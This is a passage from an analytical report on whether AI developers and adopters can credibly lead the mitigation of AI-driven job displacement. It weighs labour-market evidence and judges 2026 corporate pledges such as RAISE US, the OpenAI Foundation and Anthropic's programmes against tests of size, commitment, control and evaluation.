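# Can the companies causing labour displacement credibly lead its mitigation?

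## What would it mean for these companies to lead, and why is it in doubt?

Displacement is the loss of a job because technology or trade has removed the demand for it. Telephone operators lost their jobs this way when exchanges became automatic, as did steelworkers whose mills could not match the price of imports. Mitigation is anything that prevents such losses or reduces the harm to workers, such as slower adoption of the technology, redeployment inside the firm, retraining, income support or a share in the gains. In rich countries, governments have provided most of it, though some employers and unions have added their own schemes. In 2026 the leading artificial intelligence companies also pledged hundreds of millions of dollars to retraining, research and state pilot programmes. But they sell the systems that may displace workers, so many people doubt that they should lead mitigation.

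To "lead" mitigation could mean paying for the help, designing it, or deciding who gets it. Unemployment insurance in the United States separates these roles. Employers pay for it through a payroll tax, but nobody would say they lead it, because legislatures set the benefits and state agencies rule on each claim. A company that funds a course, writes the syllabus and picks the students holds all three roles. Most of the doubt concerns design and selection, since an AI company's money buys as much tuition as anyone else's. A company that designs the programme can favour help that suits it, such as lessons in its own products rather than income support. A company that picks the recipients can define the injured group so narrowly that hardly anyone qualifies.

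"Companies" also covers two groups, developers and adopters. Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, build and sell AI systems. Adopters are employers that use the technology and decide whether to cut, keep or move their staff. A few large firms are both, but most adopters are not developers, and the two groups have different powers. For example, Anthropic cannot keep an insurer's claims clerk in work, and the insurer has no say over what next year's models will be able to do.

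### How much displacement has AI caused so far?

It is hard to tell whether AI caused even a single round of layoffs. Suppose an insurer buys an AI system in March and dismisses 200 clerks in June. The software may be doing the clerks' work, or the insurer may only hope that it will. Sales may also have dropped in between, or managers may have hired too many people in a better year. The clerks cannot tell, and the insurer has reasons to overstate or understate AI's role, since talk of automation can please investors and anger everyone else. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, quoted in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), thinks AI has been a convenient scapegoat, because until December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting.

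Employers' own explanations for job cuts conflict. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced US job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. It counted 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 a year earlier (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026) puts AI's share at 28% for November alone. Total announced cuts over the eleven months were 692,510, down 41% from 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*), so AI's share grew partly because employers made fewer cuts for other reasons.

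Since 2025, New York has required businesses to disclose in their official layoff notices whether AI played a part. Giella reports that no notice cited AI in the first year. New York employers announced 5,334 cuts in November alone by Blumenfeld's count, so it is hard to believe that AI played no part in any layoffs. Either employers exaggerate AI's role in their announcements or they hide it in their notices, and some of both seems likely. California may produce better records under a law the governor signed in September 2026, which requires similar disclosure and a quarterly public summary. But the law takes effect only in July 2027 and, according to the law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, leaves the existing penalties unchanged.

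Economists therefore compare occupations instead of relying on what employers say. They score each occupation by its exposure, roughly how many of its tasks AI can do or already does, and ask whether exposed occupations have fared worse since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, did this with payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no economy-wide displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among less exposed workers of the same age. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The shortfall came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and less from dismissals. It persists when the researchers exclude technology firms but shrinks when they control for education. Some of the divergence began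 before generative AI, and they call their findings descriptive, not causal.

Government economists have found similar effects. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but are not losing jobs any faster than before. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment was 5 percentage points lower and earnings were 13% lower for new graduates in the most exposed subjects, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

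Other researchers find little or nothing. Fairlie and Wu used the national household survey to test whether unemployment among recent graduates jumped in the summer of 2026. They found no jump compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they added graduates who wanted a job but had not started looking. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) use claims for unemployment benefit in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*. They detect no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations, but they do find sustained rises among college-educated workers, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology sectors. The Yale Budget Lab's October analysis also found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

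These results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop earns less but is not unemployed. That loss would show up in payroll data on exposed occupations such as programming, but not in a survey of unemployment. Most likely, AI has had a real effect that is small relative to the whole labour market and falls mostly on people trying to enter exposed occupations. National unemployment was 4.1% in October.

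People whom no firm hired in the first place are not displaced workers as the term is usually defined. No employer dismissed them, so they have no severance to negotiate and no layoff notice to prove their case. A mitigation programme that admits only laid-off workers would turn away many of the people for whom the evidence of harm is strongest.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, build on a standard model in which automation moves tasks from people to machines (the displacement effect) while new tasks appear that people do better (the reinstatement effect). Labour's share of income depends on which happens faster. They argue that AI agents leave fewer tasks for people because they carry out whole workflows. If one reviewer can catch the errors of fifty bookkeeping agents, the employer has more reason to abolish the bookkeeper role than to move its bookkeepers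 to the remaining tasks. Their scores put 93% of 236 office, sales and health occupations at "moderate risk" or above in the Bay Area by 2030. But the scores come from assumptions about capability and speed of adoption, not from observed job losses, and the highest score they highlight, 0.47, is well below their high-risk threshold of 0.65.

In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) distinguishes gross disruption from its net effect. Berger expects no lasting mass unemployment, but a long series of transitions, some of them fast, with falling wages and serious hardship for the workers involved. If Berger is right, the national unemployment rate could stay low for decades even as a great many people need help.

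### What a lost job costs

Economists have measured this cost for thirty years, mostly for workers whose job losses had nothing to do with AI. The standard design came from Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993). Using Pennsylvania administrative records from 1974 to 1986, they studied people who had spent at least six years with one employer, and compared those who left firms that were shrinking by 30% or more with those who kept their jobs. The earnings of those who stayed show roughly what the leavers would have earned, so the gap between the two groups gives the cost of displacement. Long-term losses averaged 25% of previous earnings a year. Pay had begun to slip before the workers left, and the losses were large even for those who found new jobs in similar firms.

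Steven Davis and Till von Wachter extended the method to the whole country in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), using Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They looked at men with at least three years in firms of 50 or more people, and added up their lost earnings over twenty years, discounted to the date of the layoff. Mass layoffs cost these men the equivalent of 1.4 years of previous earnings when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%.

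In a newer study, *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (2020), Marta Lachowska, Alexandre Mas and Stephen Woodbury used Washington State records, which include hours worked, to study people who lost jobs in the Great Recession. Their long-term earnings losses came mostly from lower hourly wages rather than shorter hours. Moving to a worse-paying employer explained only 17% of the earnings losses. More than half of the wage loss came from the end of a good match between a particular worker and employer. Retraining cannot easily rebuild such a match, but redeployment within the firm, which only an adopter can offer, may preserve some of it.

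It is uncertain how well these figures apply to AI, because they describe people with long service, many of them in manufacturing. A 23-year-old has less tenure to lose, but a bad start can lower their pay over a whole career. And if an entire occupation shrinks, its members may face conditions like those of a recession, whatever the national unemployment rate.

### Who could pay, and what would make them

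Suppose a worker earns $60,000, an AI system can do the job for $40,000, and the worker's next job pays $45,000, a drop of 25%, the same as the Pennsylvania average. The employer gains $20,000 a year and the worker loses $15,000. The employer could cover the whole loss and still be $5,000 a year better off. Economists call this a potential improvement because the winners could compensate the losers, but nothing in the transaction requires them to.

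The calculation also assumes that the worker starts the next job immediately. Each month without work adds $3,750 to the loss, and it takes another nine months of the $5,000 annual surplus to cover that amount.

| Time out of work | Worker's loss in the first year | Employer's gain in the first year | Years until total gain catches up with total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | $20,000 | Ahead from the start |
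| Three months | $26,250 | $20,000 | 2¼ |
| Six months | $37,500 | $20,000 | 4½ |
| Twelve months | $60,000 | $20,000 | 9 |

About six weeks of unemployment cancels the first year's surplus. Whether compensation is affordable therefore depends largely on how fast people find new work, and Kaymak observes slower job-finding in exposed occupations. Over a longer period, the employer can usually still afford it. At this salary, Davis and von Wachter's estimate of the worker's lost earnings is $84,000 in good times, or about five years of the employer's gain at a 5% discount rate. In bad times it is $168,000, or about eleven years.

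All this assumes that the employer keeps the gain, and it may not. If the developer has few rivals, it can raise its price from $40,000 to $58,000, so the employer saves only $2,000 and the developer takes the other $18,000. If developers and employers both face strong competition, prices fall and the gain goes to customers, in amounts too small for any of them to notice. An employer in that market that declined to automate would pay $60,000 for what its rivals get for $40,000. The worker loses $15,000 in every case. Demanding that the dismissing firm pay can therefore mean billing a company that has no gain to pay from, while the developer that did profit has no connection to the worker.

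Faivre and Cen (2026) generalise the point in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that those who cause AI's social harms are mostly not the people who suffer them. They also cite Falk and Tsoukalas's argument, not included in the table above, that workers who lose their jobs spend less, which hurts other businesses, and that the firm that dismissed them has no reason to account for those losses either.

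### The case for company leadership, and the case against

People who want the companies to lead argue that AI developers and adopters will receive the gains from AI before anyone else, so they can pay for mitigation without waiting for a budget vote. They can also move faster than a legislature. California's disclosure law, which only requires employers to state a reason, takes effect nine months after its signing, and the federal bill on the same subject has been before Congress since last year.

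These companies can also see displacement coming earlier than governments can. A developer tests a model before anyone else can use it and may learn months ahead which tasks it can do, while an adopter knows its own staffing plans. Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to Blumenfeld. Whatever the reason for those cuts, a firm that plans four years ahead has time to retrain people or to make some of the reductions through retirements. A government office usually hears of a layoff about two months before it happens. Employers also control the jobs themselves, so they can move a clerk to another department, which no public agency can do.

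The case is serious, but it relies on strengths that different companies hold. Developers know about the models, while adopters control the jobs, and either or neither may have the money. The claim to foresight also looks weak, because industry leaders with privileged views of the technology disagree about whether there is much to mitigate. Fairlie and Wu record statements from three of them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that he expected more displacement by now than has occurred. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense".

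Opponents reply that the problem is incentive rather than ability to pay. The employer in the worked example could compensate the worker but has no reason to, and a voluntary programme does not change that. A company can also withdraw voluntary support, most likely in a downturn, when the losses are largest. It has an interest in finding that its product did little harm. A visible programme may also reduce the pressure on lawmakers to act, which would greatly benefit a firm that would otherwise face a tax. Faivre and Cen note that taxation already comes with independent public auditing, and that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority, so public action need not be as slow as the companies' supporters assume. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation, argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* that uncertainty about the scale of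 job loss is no excuse for failing to enact help now.

The heads of the AI developers do not claim that their companies should handle all of the mitigation. Amodei has stressed the role of taxation in redistribution, and Altman has proposed a fund that would distribute gains from owning AI capital. The disagreement is over how much the companies should control in the meantime, and how anyone would know whether they were doing it well.

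### Four tests

Four tests make that judgement possible for any programme, whoever runs it: size, commitment, control and results. A company that only pays has to pass the tests of size and commitment. If it also designs the help or chooses who receives it, control and results matter as much.

1. **Does the money match the harm?** A large pledge can be small per person. If each of the 142,393 US job cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2026 cost a worker $15,000 a year, the bill would be about $2.1 billion a year. At $84,000 each, the lifetime figure from the worked example, it would be about $12 billion. These are rough sums, since the cuts are announcements and the attribution is the employers' own, and they leave out everyone whom no firm hired. They do give a sense of scale: $500 million spread over the same people comes to some $3,500 each, once.

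2. **Does the promise bind?** A press release binds nobody. A contract, a collective agreement or a statute does, provided that somebody with a stake in it can go to court. It helps to ask what happens if the company has a bad year or changes its chief executive, and how the length of the promise compares with that of the harm. Earnings losses run for twenty years, and few corporate programmes have been designed to last for five.

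3. **Is control separate from the payer?** What counts is who sets the eligibility rules, who can stop the money, and who decides whether to publish a bad result. An outside board passes only if the company cannot replace its members when it dislikes their decisions.

4. **Do the organisers measure results against a comparison group?** A comparison group consists of similar people who did not get the help, and their outcomes show what would have happened without it. Enrolments, certificates and even job placements cannot do this. Fairlie and Wu show that unemployment among young graduates runs nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year. A course that enrolled jobless graduates in June and counted how many had work by October would report a success even if it had taught them nothing.

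## What have AI companies committed, and who controls the money?

AI companies and their partners made four large commitments in 2026 that directly address AI's effect on jobs. RAISE US, a new nonprofit, has collected promises of more than $735 million, the OpenAI Foundation has committed $250 million, and Anthropic has committed $200 million to research and $150 million to a fellowship. These add up to about $1.3 billion, but some of that may be counted twice because Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation also give to RAISE US. Some of the money comes from banks, carmakers and charities rather than AI companies.

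### RAISE US

Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican and former governor of Indiana, launched RAISE US on 25 June 2026. Raimondo is its chief executive. Its "anchor partners" are Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). About 25 other employers and philanthropies joined at the start, including Bank of America, General Motors, UPS and Mastercard. The group therefore includes both companies that develop AI and companies that adopt it. Two of the adopters, IBM and Workday, have cited AI as a reason for deep job cuts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big companies aim to ease AI transition for American workers*.

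RAISE US works through state governors because, according to Raimondo, they "can move faster" than the federal government (PYMNTS, *New Bipartisan Non-Profit Aims to Ease AI-Driven Workforce Transition*, 2026). States also run most community colleges and set some of the taxes that affect whether an employer retrains people or dismisses them. RAISE US is exploring changes to those taxes (Boak, *AI is plowing through the workplace*, 2026). Most of its budget will go to pilot programmes. Participating states will help fund them, and about 15 staff and consultants will oversee them.

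The first four states are Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. In Arkansas, RAISE US is supporting LAUNCH, an AI-powered service that points students and jobseekers to courses and employers. Maryland will offer recent high-school graduates a "service year" in understaffed fields such as health care. It will also hold a competition for new ways to help people change careers, and run an accelerator for displaced workers who want to start a business. RAISE US announced no specific projects for Connecticut or Utah at the launch.

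Two further pilots would pay workers directly. Wage insurance temporarily covers part of the pay gap for a displaced worker who takes a lower-paid job. If someone's pay drops from $60,000 to $45,000, a scheme that covers half the gap pays $7,500 a year. Short-time compensation applies before anyone loses a job. For example, an insurer with a fifth less work for its 100 clerks can put them all on a four-day week instead of dismissing 20, and the state pays each clerk part of the missing day's wages as a partial unemployment benefit. This suits a temporary slump better than a permanent change. If an AI system keeps doing a fifth of the work, the clerks must stay on short weeks indefinitely, find other duties or face the layoffs later.

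Of the pilots, the service year best fits the evidence on who AI has harmed so far, because it takes people no firm has hired yet. Wage insurance and short-time compensation only help people who have already had a job.

No pilot results appear to have come out yet, which is unsurprising after five months. The main news since June is new funding. Allen (2026), in *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce*, reported on 29 October that Apple, AT&T, the Bezos family, Google and Walmart had joined, taking total commitments past $735 million towards a target of $1 billion.

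### Who controls RAISE US?

Raimondo calls RAISE US "an independent effort", and the makeup of its board partly supports that claim. None of the six directors announced at the launch represents an AI developer. One of them, Julie Mikuta, comes from a philanthropy that funds the group, and no union has a seat. It is less clear who appoints the directors and who could remove them.

Worker organisations have two places on the 23-member advisory board, held by Liz Shuler, head of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, and Ai-jen Poo, head of the National Domestic Workers Alliance. Other advisers include the economists David Autor, Erik Brynjolfsson and Raj Chetty, and senior figures from at least five of the funders. But advisers normally cannot stop a payment or dismiss a chief executive.

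The companies have more say over the pilots than over the board. RAISE US asks its employer members to "co-design" the pilots, and the developers take part too. One practical reason is that nobody can test redeployment inside a firm without the firm's agreement. But companies are then designing the help as well as paying for it, and an employer can decline to join a pilot it expects to be costly or embarrassing.

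RAISE US protects its policy lab, which will turn the results of pilots into recommendations for governments, from this influence by accepting no corporate contributions for it. This safeguard is real but limited. Corporate money for the pilots still helps the lab indirectly, because it leaves more charitable money for the lab. It is also unclear how the rule applies to the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally a charity but whose wealth depends on OpenAI's share price. Raimondo is also a chair of a separate commission on AI and work, which two think tanks organised and Google funds. Harry Holzer, an economist on that commission, told *The New York Times*, in an article republished by *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, that the commission's members would not hesitate to discuss taxing excess profits.

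RAISE US does not disclose how much each donor has promised, which makes two of the four tests hard to apply. Outsiders cannot compare a company's gift with its gains from AI or with the number of jobs it has cut. They also could not tell whether a company had quietly reduced its payments, because new donors would keep the total rising. Publishing each donor's pledge and payments once a year would fix this at almost no cost.

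Outside experts disagree about how much the group adds. Sam Manning of GovAI, a think tank, approves of running pilots in several states to learn what works for different kinds of worker. Jane Oates, who ran federal employment and training under President Obama, points out that states as different as Texas and Massachusetts have already raised private money and worked with employers. She doubts that Raimondo has looked at what they did. The two views are compatible, because a state may already have good programmes without knowing whether they would work for an accounts clerk whose occupation is shrinking.

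### How many people could the money reach?

RAISE US plans to spend its first $500 million over three to four years, or $125 million to $167 million a year. If helping one person costs $10,000 and none of the money goes to staff or research, the group could help about 12,500 to 16,700 people a year.

By Challenger's count, US employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or about 12,900 a month. A full year of RAISE US spending would therefore cover roughly one month of those cuts. Raising more money would help only a little, as the table shows, assuming the group spent the larger sums over the same period.

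| Total budget | Spending per year | People helped per year at $10,000 each | Months of AI-attributed cuts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $125–167 million | 12,500–16,700 | 1.0–1.3 |
| $735 million | $184–245 million | 18,400–24,500 | 1.4–1.9 |
| $1 billion | $250–333 million | 25,000–33,300 | 1.9–2.6 |

These figures could be too generous or too harsh. The count has the weaknesses described earlier. Some dismissed workers will find good jobs without help, but $10,000 does not buy much. Two years of wage insurance at $7,500 a year costs $15,000 per person, which would reduce the number of people on the first line to between 8,300 and 11,100.

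The Bureau of Labor Statistics has counted about 1.5 million to 2 million layoffs and discharges of all kinds in most months of recent years, which is low by historical standards. At that rate, 16,700 people are laid off in well under a day. Most layoffs have nothing to do with AI, but a programme that could not tell which ones did would have to choose among everyone laid off.

Public budgets are also larger, though the gap is narrower in training than elsewhere. For fiscal year 2024, Congress provided about $1.1 billion in grants to states for displaced workers. RAISE US's first budget equals 11% to 15% of that each year, which is a lot for a private group. But RAISE US itself puts total annual US spending on colleges, job training and unemployment benefits at hundreds of billions of dollars, so even $1 billion spent in a single year would be less than 1% of that.

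Holcomb, the co-founder, does not dispute this. PYMNTS quotes Holcomb as saying that "a billion dollars wouldn't be enough to affect the need that is out there". RAISE US makes more sense as a way to find out what governments should pay for. For that purpose, the number of people it reaches matters less than whether its evaluations show what works. The group says it will measure success by whether workers "land and keep good jobs". That is better than counting enrolments, but it does not show how many workers would have found good jobs anyway. The pilots with academic researchers are the most likely to include a comparison group.

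### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit still controls the company after a restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held shares and rights to shares in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Until recently it gave away very little. Its grants totalled $7.6 million in 2024, according to Beaty's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (2026), and about $41 million in 2025.

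In March 2026 Bret Taylor, the chair of the OpenAI Foundation, said that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* lists "jobs and economic impact" as one of four areas, alongside curing diseases, AI resilience and community programmes, but the headline on Beaty's article presents the investment as money for lost jobs.

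*Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, by Siddarth and Zaremba, gives a figure of an initial $250 million for economic work. Some of the money will pay for better measurement of AI's effects, including who gains when AI creates value (workers, firms, customers or shareholders). Some will help workers and communities during the transition, through measures such as easier access to unemployment insurance, wage insurance and help in moving to growing industries. The rest will go to longer-term ideas such as public wealth funds and taxes on unusually high profits. Siddarth and Zaremba acknowledge that the evidence on traditional retraining is mixed, and they want to judge programmes by whether people end up with better work and more stability.

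They expected to announce the first initiatives before the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, there is no public sign of a grant from the $250 million. Around the start of October, the OpenAI Foundation's home page listed three priority programmes, and the economic work was not among them. The foundation's gift to RAISE US may come out of this budget, but that is only a guess, because RAISE US does not disclose individual donations.

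A general inability to make grants does not seem to have caused the delay. The foundation has approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on *The New York Times*. For instance, the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 nonprofits that provide community services, arts or local journalism. The foundation has also joined the Rockefeller Foundation in a $50 million partnership to help cities improve public services with AI. Both programmes may help some displaced workers, but that is not their main purpose.

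The foundation can afford much more than $250 million, which is about 0.15% of the value of its OpenAI holdings. Those holdings are not cash, and selling a large block of shares could lower their price. Still, selling 1% of them at that valuation would raise almost seven times the $250 million to spend on displaced workers.

The foundation is not independent of OpenAI either. Taylor chairs the boards of both, and Zaremba co-founded the company. When RAISE US announced the foundation's support, it quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the foundation's behalf. Charity law requires the foundation to use its money for a charitable purpose, and regulators can enforce that. But its stated purpose, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is broad enough that its directors could move the whole $250 million to medical research, and no displaced worker would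 have grounds to sue.

### Anthropic's research fund and fellowship

Anthropic announced two investments in June 2026, which its *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes as additions to its policy proposals. The larger is a $200 million research fund that pays for trials of ways to help workers rather than for large-scale help, although participants may receive training or income.

Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund*, published in July 2026, prioritises research on how firms introduce AI, how people change jobs, income support, worker stakes in AI's gains, and public investment. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund could pay for about 7 to 40 projects. Universities, research institutes and nonprofits with experience of field experiments can apply.

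Anthropic suggests some unusually ambitious projects. One is a "fire drill", in which a state would rapidly expand its best training programmes to see whether they still work at a much larger scale. Small courses often do well with carefully chosen students and experienced teachers, then disappoint when a government expands them. Anthropic also wants researchers to test guaranteed jobs and long-term basic income, and to study who would ultimately bear the cost of a tax on tokens, the units of text or data that an AI model processes. Because Anthropic sells tokens, it has an interest in what that study finds.

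The fund does best on the fourth test, because large randomised trials are among the projects Anthropic most wants to fund. These trials decide by chance who enters the programme and who joins a comparison group, so differences in later earnings come from the programme and not from who signed up. Anthropic is also looking for partners who will publish what they learn at key milestones instead of waiting until the end.

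Outside control over the money is weaker, because Anthropic chose the priorities and its agenda mentions no outside panel to select the winners. University researchers can usually publish an unwelcome result, but only if someone funds the study. An independent selection panel, or a rule that Anthropic must publish its reasons for rejecting proposals, would make it easier to tell whether the company was avoiding awkward questions. Anthropic had announced no awards when it published the agenda.

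The other investment is Claude Corps, a $150 million fellowship that will pay 1,000 people $85,000 each to spend a year helping nonprofits use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Corps*, applicants need no degree but must have less than two years of full-time work experience. This limit excludes a claims clerk who loses a job at 45, but the fellowship suits young people trying to start a career, the group for whom the evidence of harm is strongest.

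The main drawback of Claude Corps is its cost of $150,000 per fellow. Salaries take $85 million of the $150 million budget. At least 400 host organisations receive $10,000 each, another $4 million in total, plus free credits for Claude (Gamboa, 2026, *Anthropic announces 'Claude Corps' to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively*). That leaves about $61 million for benefits, training, administration and evaluation. The nonprofits and the people they serve also benefit, so it would be unfair to treat the whole sum as the cost of helping 1,000 young workers. But the same money would pay for 15,000 places on a $10,000 course.

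Three organisations run the fellowship. Anthropic pays for it and leads the strategy. CodePath, a nonprofit that teaches computer science, recruits and employs the fellows. Social Finance, another nonprofit, handles the money and leads the evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Prospective Fellows*. Having someone other than Anthropic measure the results is a good start, but Social Finance is also building the financial vehicle that would allow the programme to grow, so it has its own reason to hope for a favourable result.

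The first 100 fellows were due to start in October 2026, with later groups following in January and August 2027. Anthropic will evaluate the first year before deciding whether to continue. It plans to track the fellows' skills and career prospects but has not announced a comparison group. If more qualified people apply than there are places, CodePath could easily create one by choosing among them by lottery and tracking those who missed out.

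### Anthropic's policy framework

Anthropic (2026) also published an Economic Policy Framework in June, which recommends different government responses at three levels of unemployment.

| Level | Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | About 5% | Savings accounts that could hold shares in AI companies, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff |
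| Tier 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for badly affected industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out, rules to manage the pace of displacement |
| Tier 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, with new taxes, basic income and public wealth funds as options to study |

The framework goes further than most corporate policy papers. In Tier 2, Anthropic would support regulation that slows job losses if it applied to every firm. It reasons that a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals, like the employer in the earlier example that declined to automate. Anthropic also says voluntary efforts cannot replace government rules that apply equally to every company.

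Its best-known promise is less definite. Anthropic writes that "we are ready and willing to pay our fair share", but gives no sum, tax rate or formula. The promise appears in Tier 3, where Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". Tier 3 would require US unemployment to exceed the 14.8% of April 2020, or perhaps the roughly 25% of 1933, depending on which peak Anthropic means. The rate was 4.1% in October 2026, below even the first tier, and since 1948 the monthly rate has passed 10% only in 1982–83 and 2020.

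Anthropic says elsewhere that it is willing to help fund everything it recommends, which would include Tier 1. But under the framework, the government pays for wage insurance, and Anthropic has not said how much it would contribute or through which tax. The commitment would be more convincing if Anthropic named a tax it would support now, even a small one, with a rate that rises with displacement.

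The main trigger, unemployment, also misses graduates who settle for worse jobs, so AI could badly damage young people's careers while the country remained in Tier 1. Anthropic recognises the problem and suggests that governments watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of income as well, but it does not say what level of any of these should trigger a response.

### Training and certificates

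AI developers also run training schemes for the general public, mostly to teach people to use AI. These reach far more people than the programmes above and spend much less on each of them. In November 2026, OpenAI gave £1 million to the King's Trust, a British youth charity, to train up to 25,000 young people over 18 months, or £40 a person. The target covers everyone who takes part, whether or not they find work. The scheme gives priority to young people who are not in work or education. £40 may buy each of them a useful introduction to AI, but it cannot pay for much individual teaching or any income support.

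OpenAI's plans in the United States are larger. In September 2025 it announced certificates in AI skills, with Walmart among its first partners, and a goal of certifying 10 million Americans by 2030. Microsoft had launched its Elevate programme two months earlier, promising $4 billion in cash and technology over five years to schools, colleges and nonprofits. It aimed to help 20 million people earn AI credentials within two years. Both headline targets count certificates. A certificate shows that someone finished a course and may help them get an interview, but neither target requires anyone to find work.

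Google goes further by reporting outcomes for its Career Certificates, which prepare people for jobs such as IT support and data analysis. More than 70% of US graduates report a new job, a promotion, a raise or a similar benefit within six months. This is more informative than an enrolment figure, but it comes from a survey of graduates and has no comparison group. People who finish an online course are probably more determined than those who drop out, and many would have found better work without it.

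According to Social Finance's *Building AI Leaders for the Public Good*, Google has also put $100 million into a fund, managed by Social Finance, that helps people take these courses. Students pay nothing upfront and repay the fund only if they get a job that pays at least $40,000 a year. The fund loses money on students who do not find such a job, so it has an incentive to focus on jobs as well as enrolments.

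Amazon and Microsoft also train their own staff. Amazon's Career Choice pays tuition for hourly employees, including for careers outside the company. Microsoft has started to train its junior lawyers in several parts of the business, so that it can move them if AI takes over some of their work. Brad Smith, its president, told *The New York Times* that the company could do the same for "almost any job we have". That could help a worker more than a certificate would, because the worker would stay employed and keep some of the value of knowing one employer well. It remains to be seen whether Microsoft will move those lawyers if it needs fewer of them.

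Unions take part in some of this work. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced an academy, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, that aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years to use AI in the classroom. That comes to about $58 a teacher. Microsoft also agreed in 2023 to share information about AI with the AFL-CIO and to consider workers' views as it develops products. These arrangements give unions some influence over training and perhaps over design, but they do not give displaced workers a claim to money.

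### The commitments against the four tests

| Commitment | Does the money match the harm? | Does the promise bind? | Is control separate from the payer? | Is there a comparison group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE US, over $735 million | No. A year's spending covers one to two months of AI-attributed cuts | Unclear, because donors' sums and terms are not public | Partly. AI companies have no directors, but they help design pilots | Likely in the pilots with academics, uncertain in the others |
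| OpenAI Foundation, $250 million | Too early to say, with no known grants | Weakly. The money must serve a charitable purpose, but not this one | No. The same person chairs the foundation and OpenAI | None yet, though the foundation promises rigorous evaluation |
| Anthropic research fund, $200 million | Pays for evidence more than for help | Not until Anthropic signs grant agreements | Partly. Outside researchers run the studies, but Anthropic sets the priorities | Yes, in the randomised trials that it wants to fund |
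| Claude Corps, $150 million | No. It has 1,000 places | For one year, through each fellow's employment contract | Partly. Anthropic leads the strategy, and nonprofits recruit and evaluate | None announced |
| Anthropic's "fair share" statement | No sum given | No, unless a legislature passes a tax | Yes, if a government collects and spends the money | Depends on the law |
| Public training and certificates | Many people, but little money for each | No. The numbers are targets | Mostly no. Companies usually shape the courses | Not in Google's published job figure. The OpenAI and Microsoft targets count certificates |

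## What happened when automating employers agreed funds with unions?

Displaced workers could enforce almost none of the 2026 pledges in court. Some earlier employers made enforceable promises in order to automate, usually because a union could otherwise have stopped them or made automation very expensive. Three American cases show what such bargains can achieve: a 1960 agreement on the Pacific docks, a 1959 committee in meatpacking, and a royalty that coal companies began paying in 1946. The firms that paid were all adopters of labour-replacing technology, and payments by its makers are much rarer.

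### The longshoremen's bargain

Until the 1960s, gangs of longshoremen moved most of the cargo in Pacific ports by hand, under rules that their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had built up since a long strike in 1934. The rules protected the men from overwork but also created work. For many goods, a sling load could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. Eight men staffed the hold at each hatch, four working while four rested. If cargo arrived on a pallet, longshoremen had to set it down on the dock and move it to another pallet before loading it.

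According to *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979), the ILWU decided in 1957 to let employers "buy out the property rights" that registered longshoremen held in their work rules. Trucks and railways were taking coastal cargo from the ships, and the union's leaders thought the government might impose a worse deal if they refused to change.

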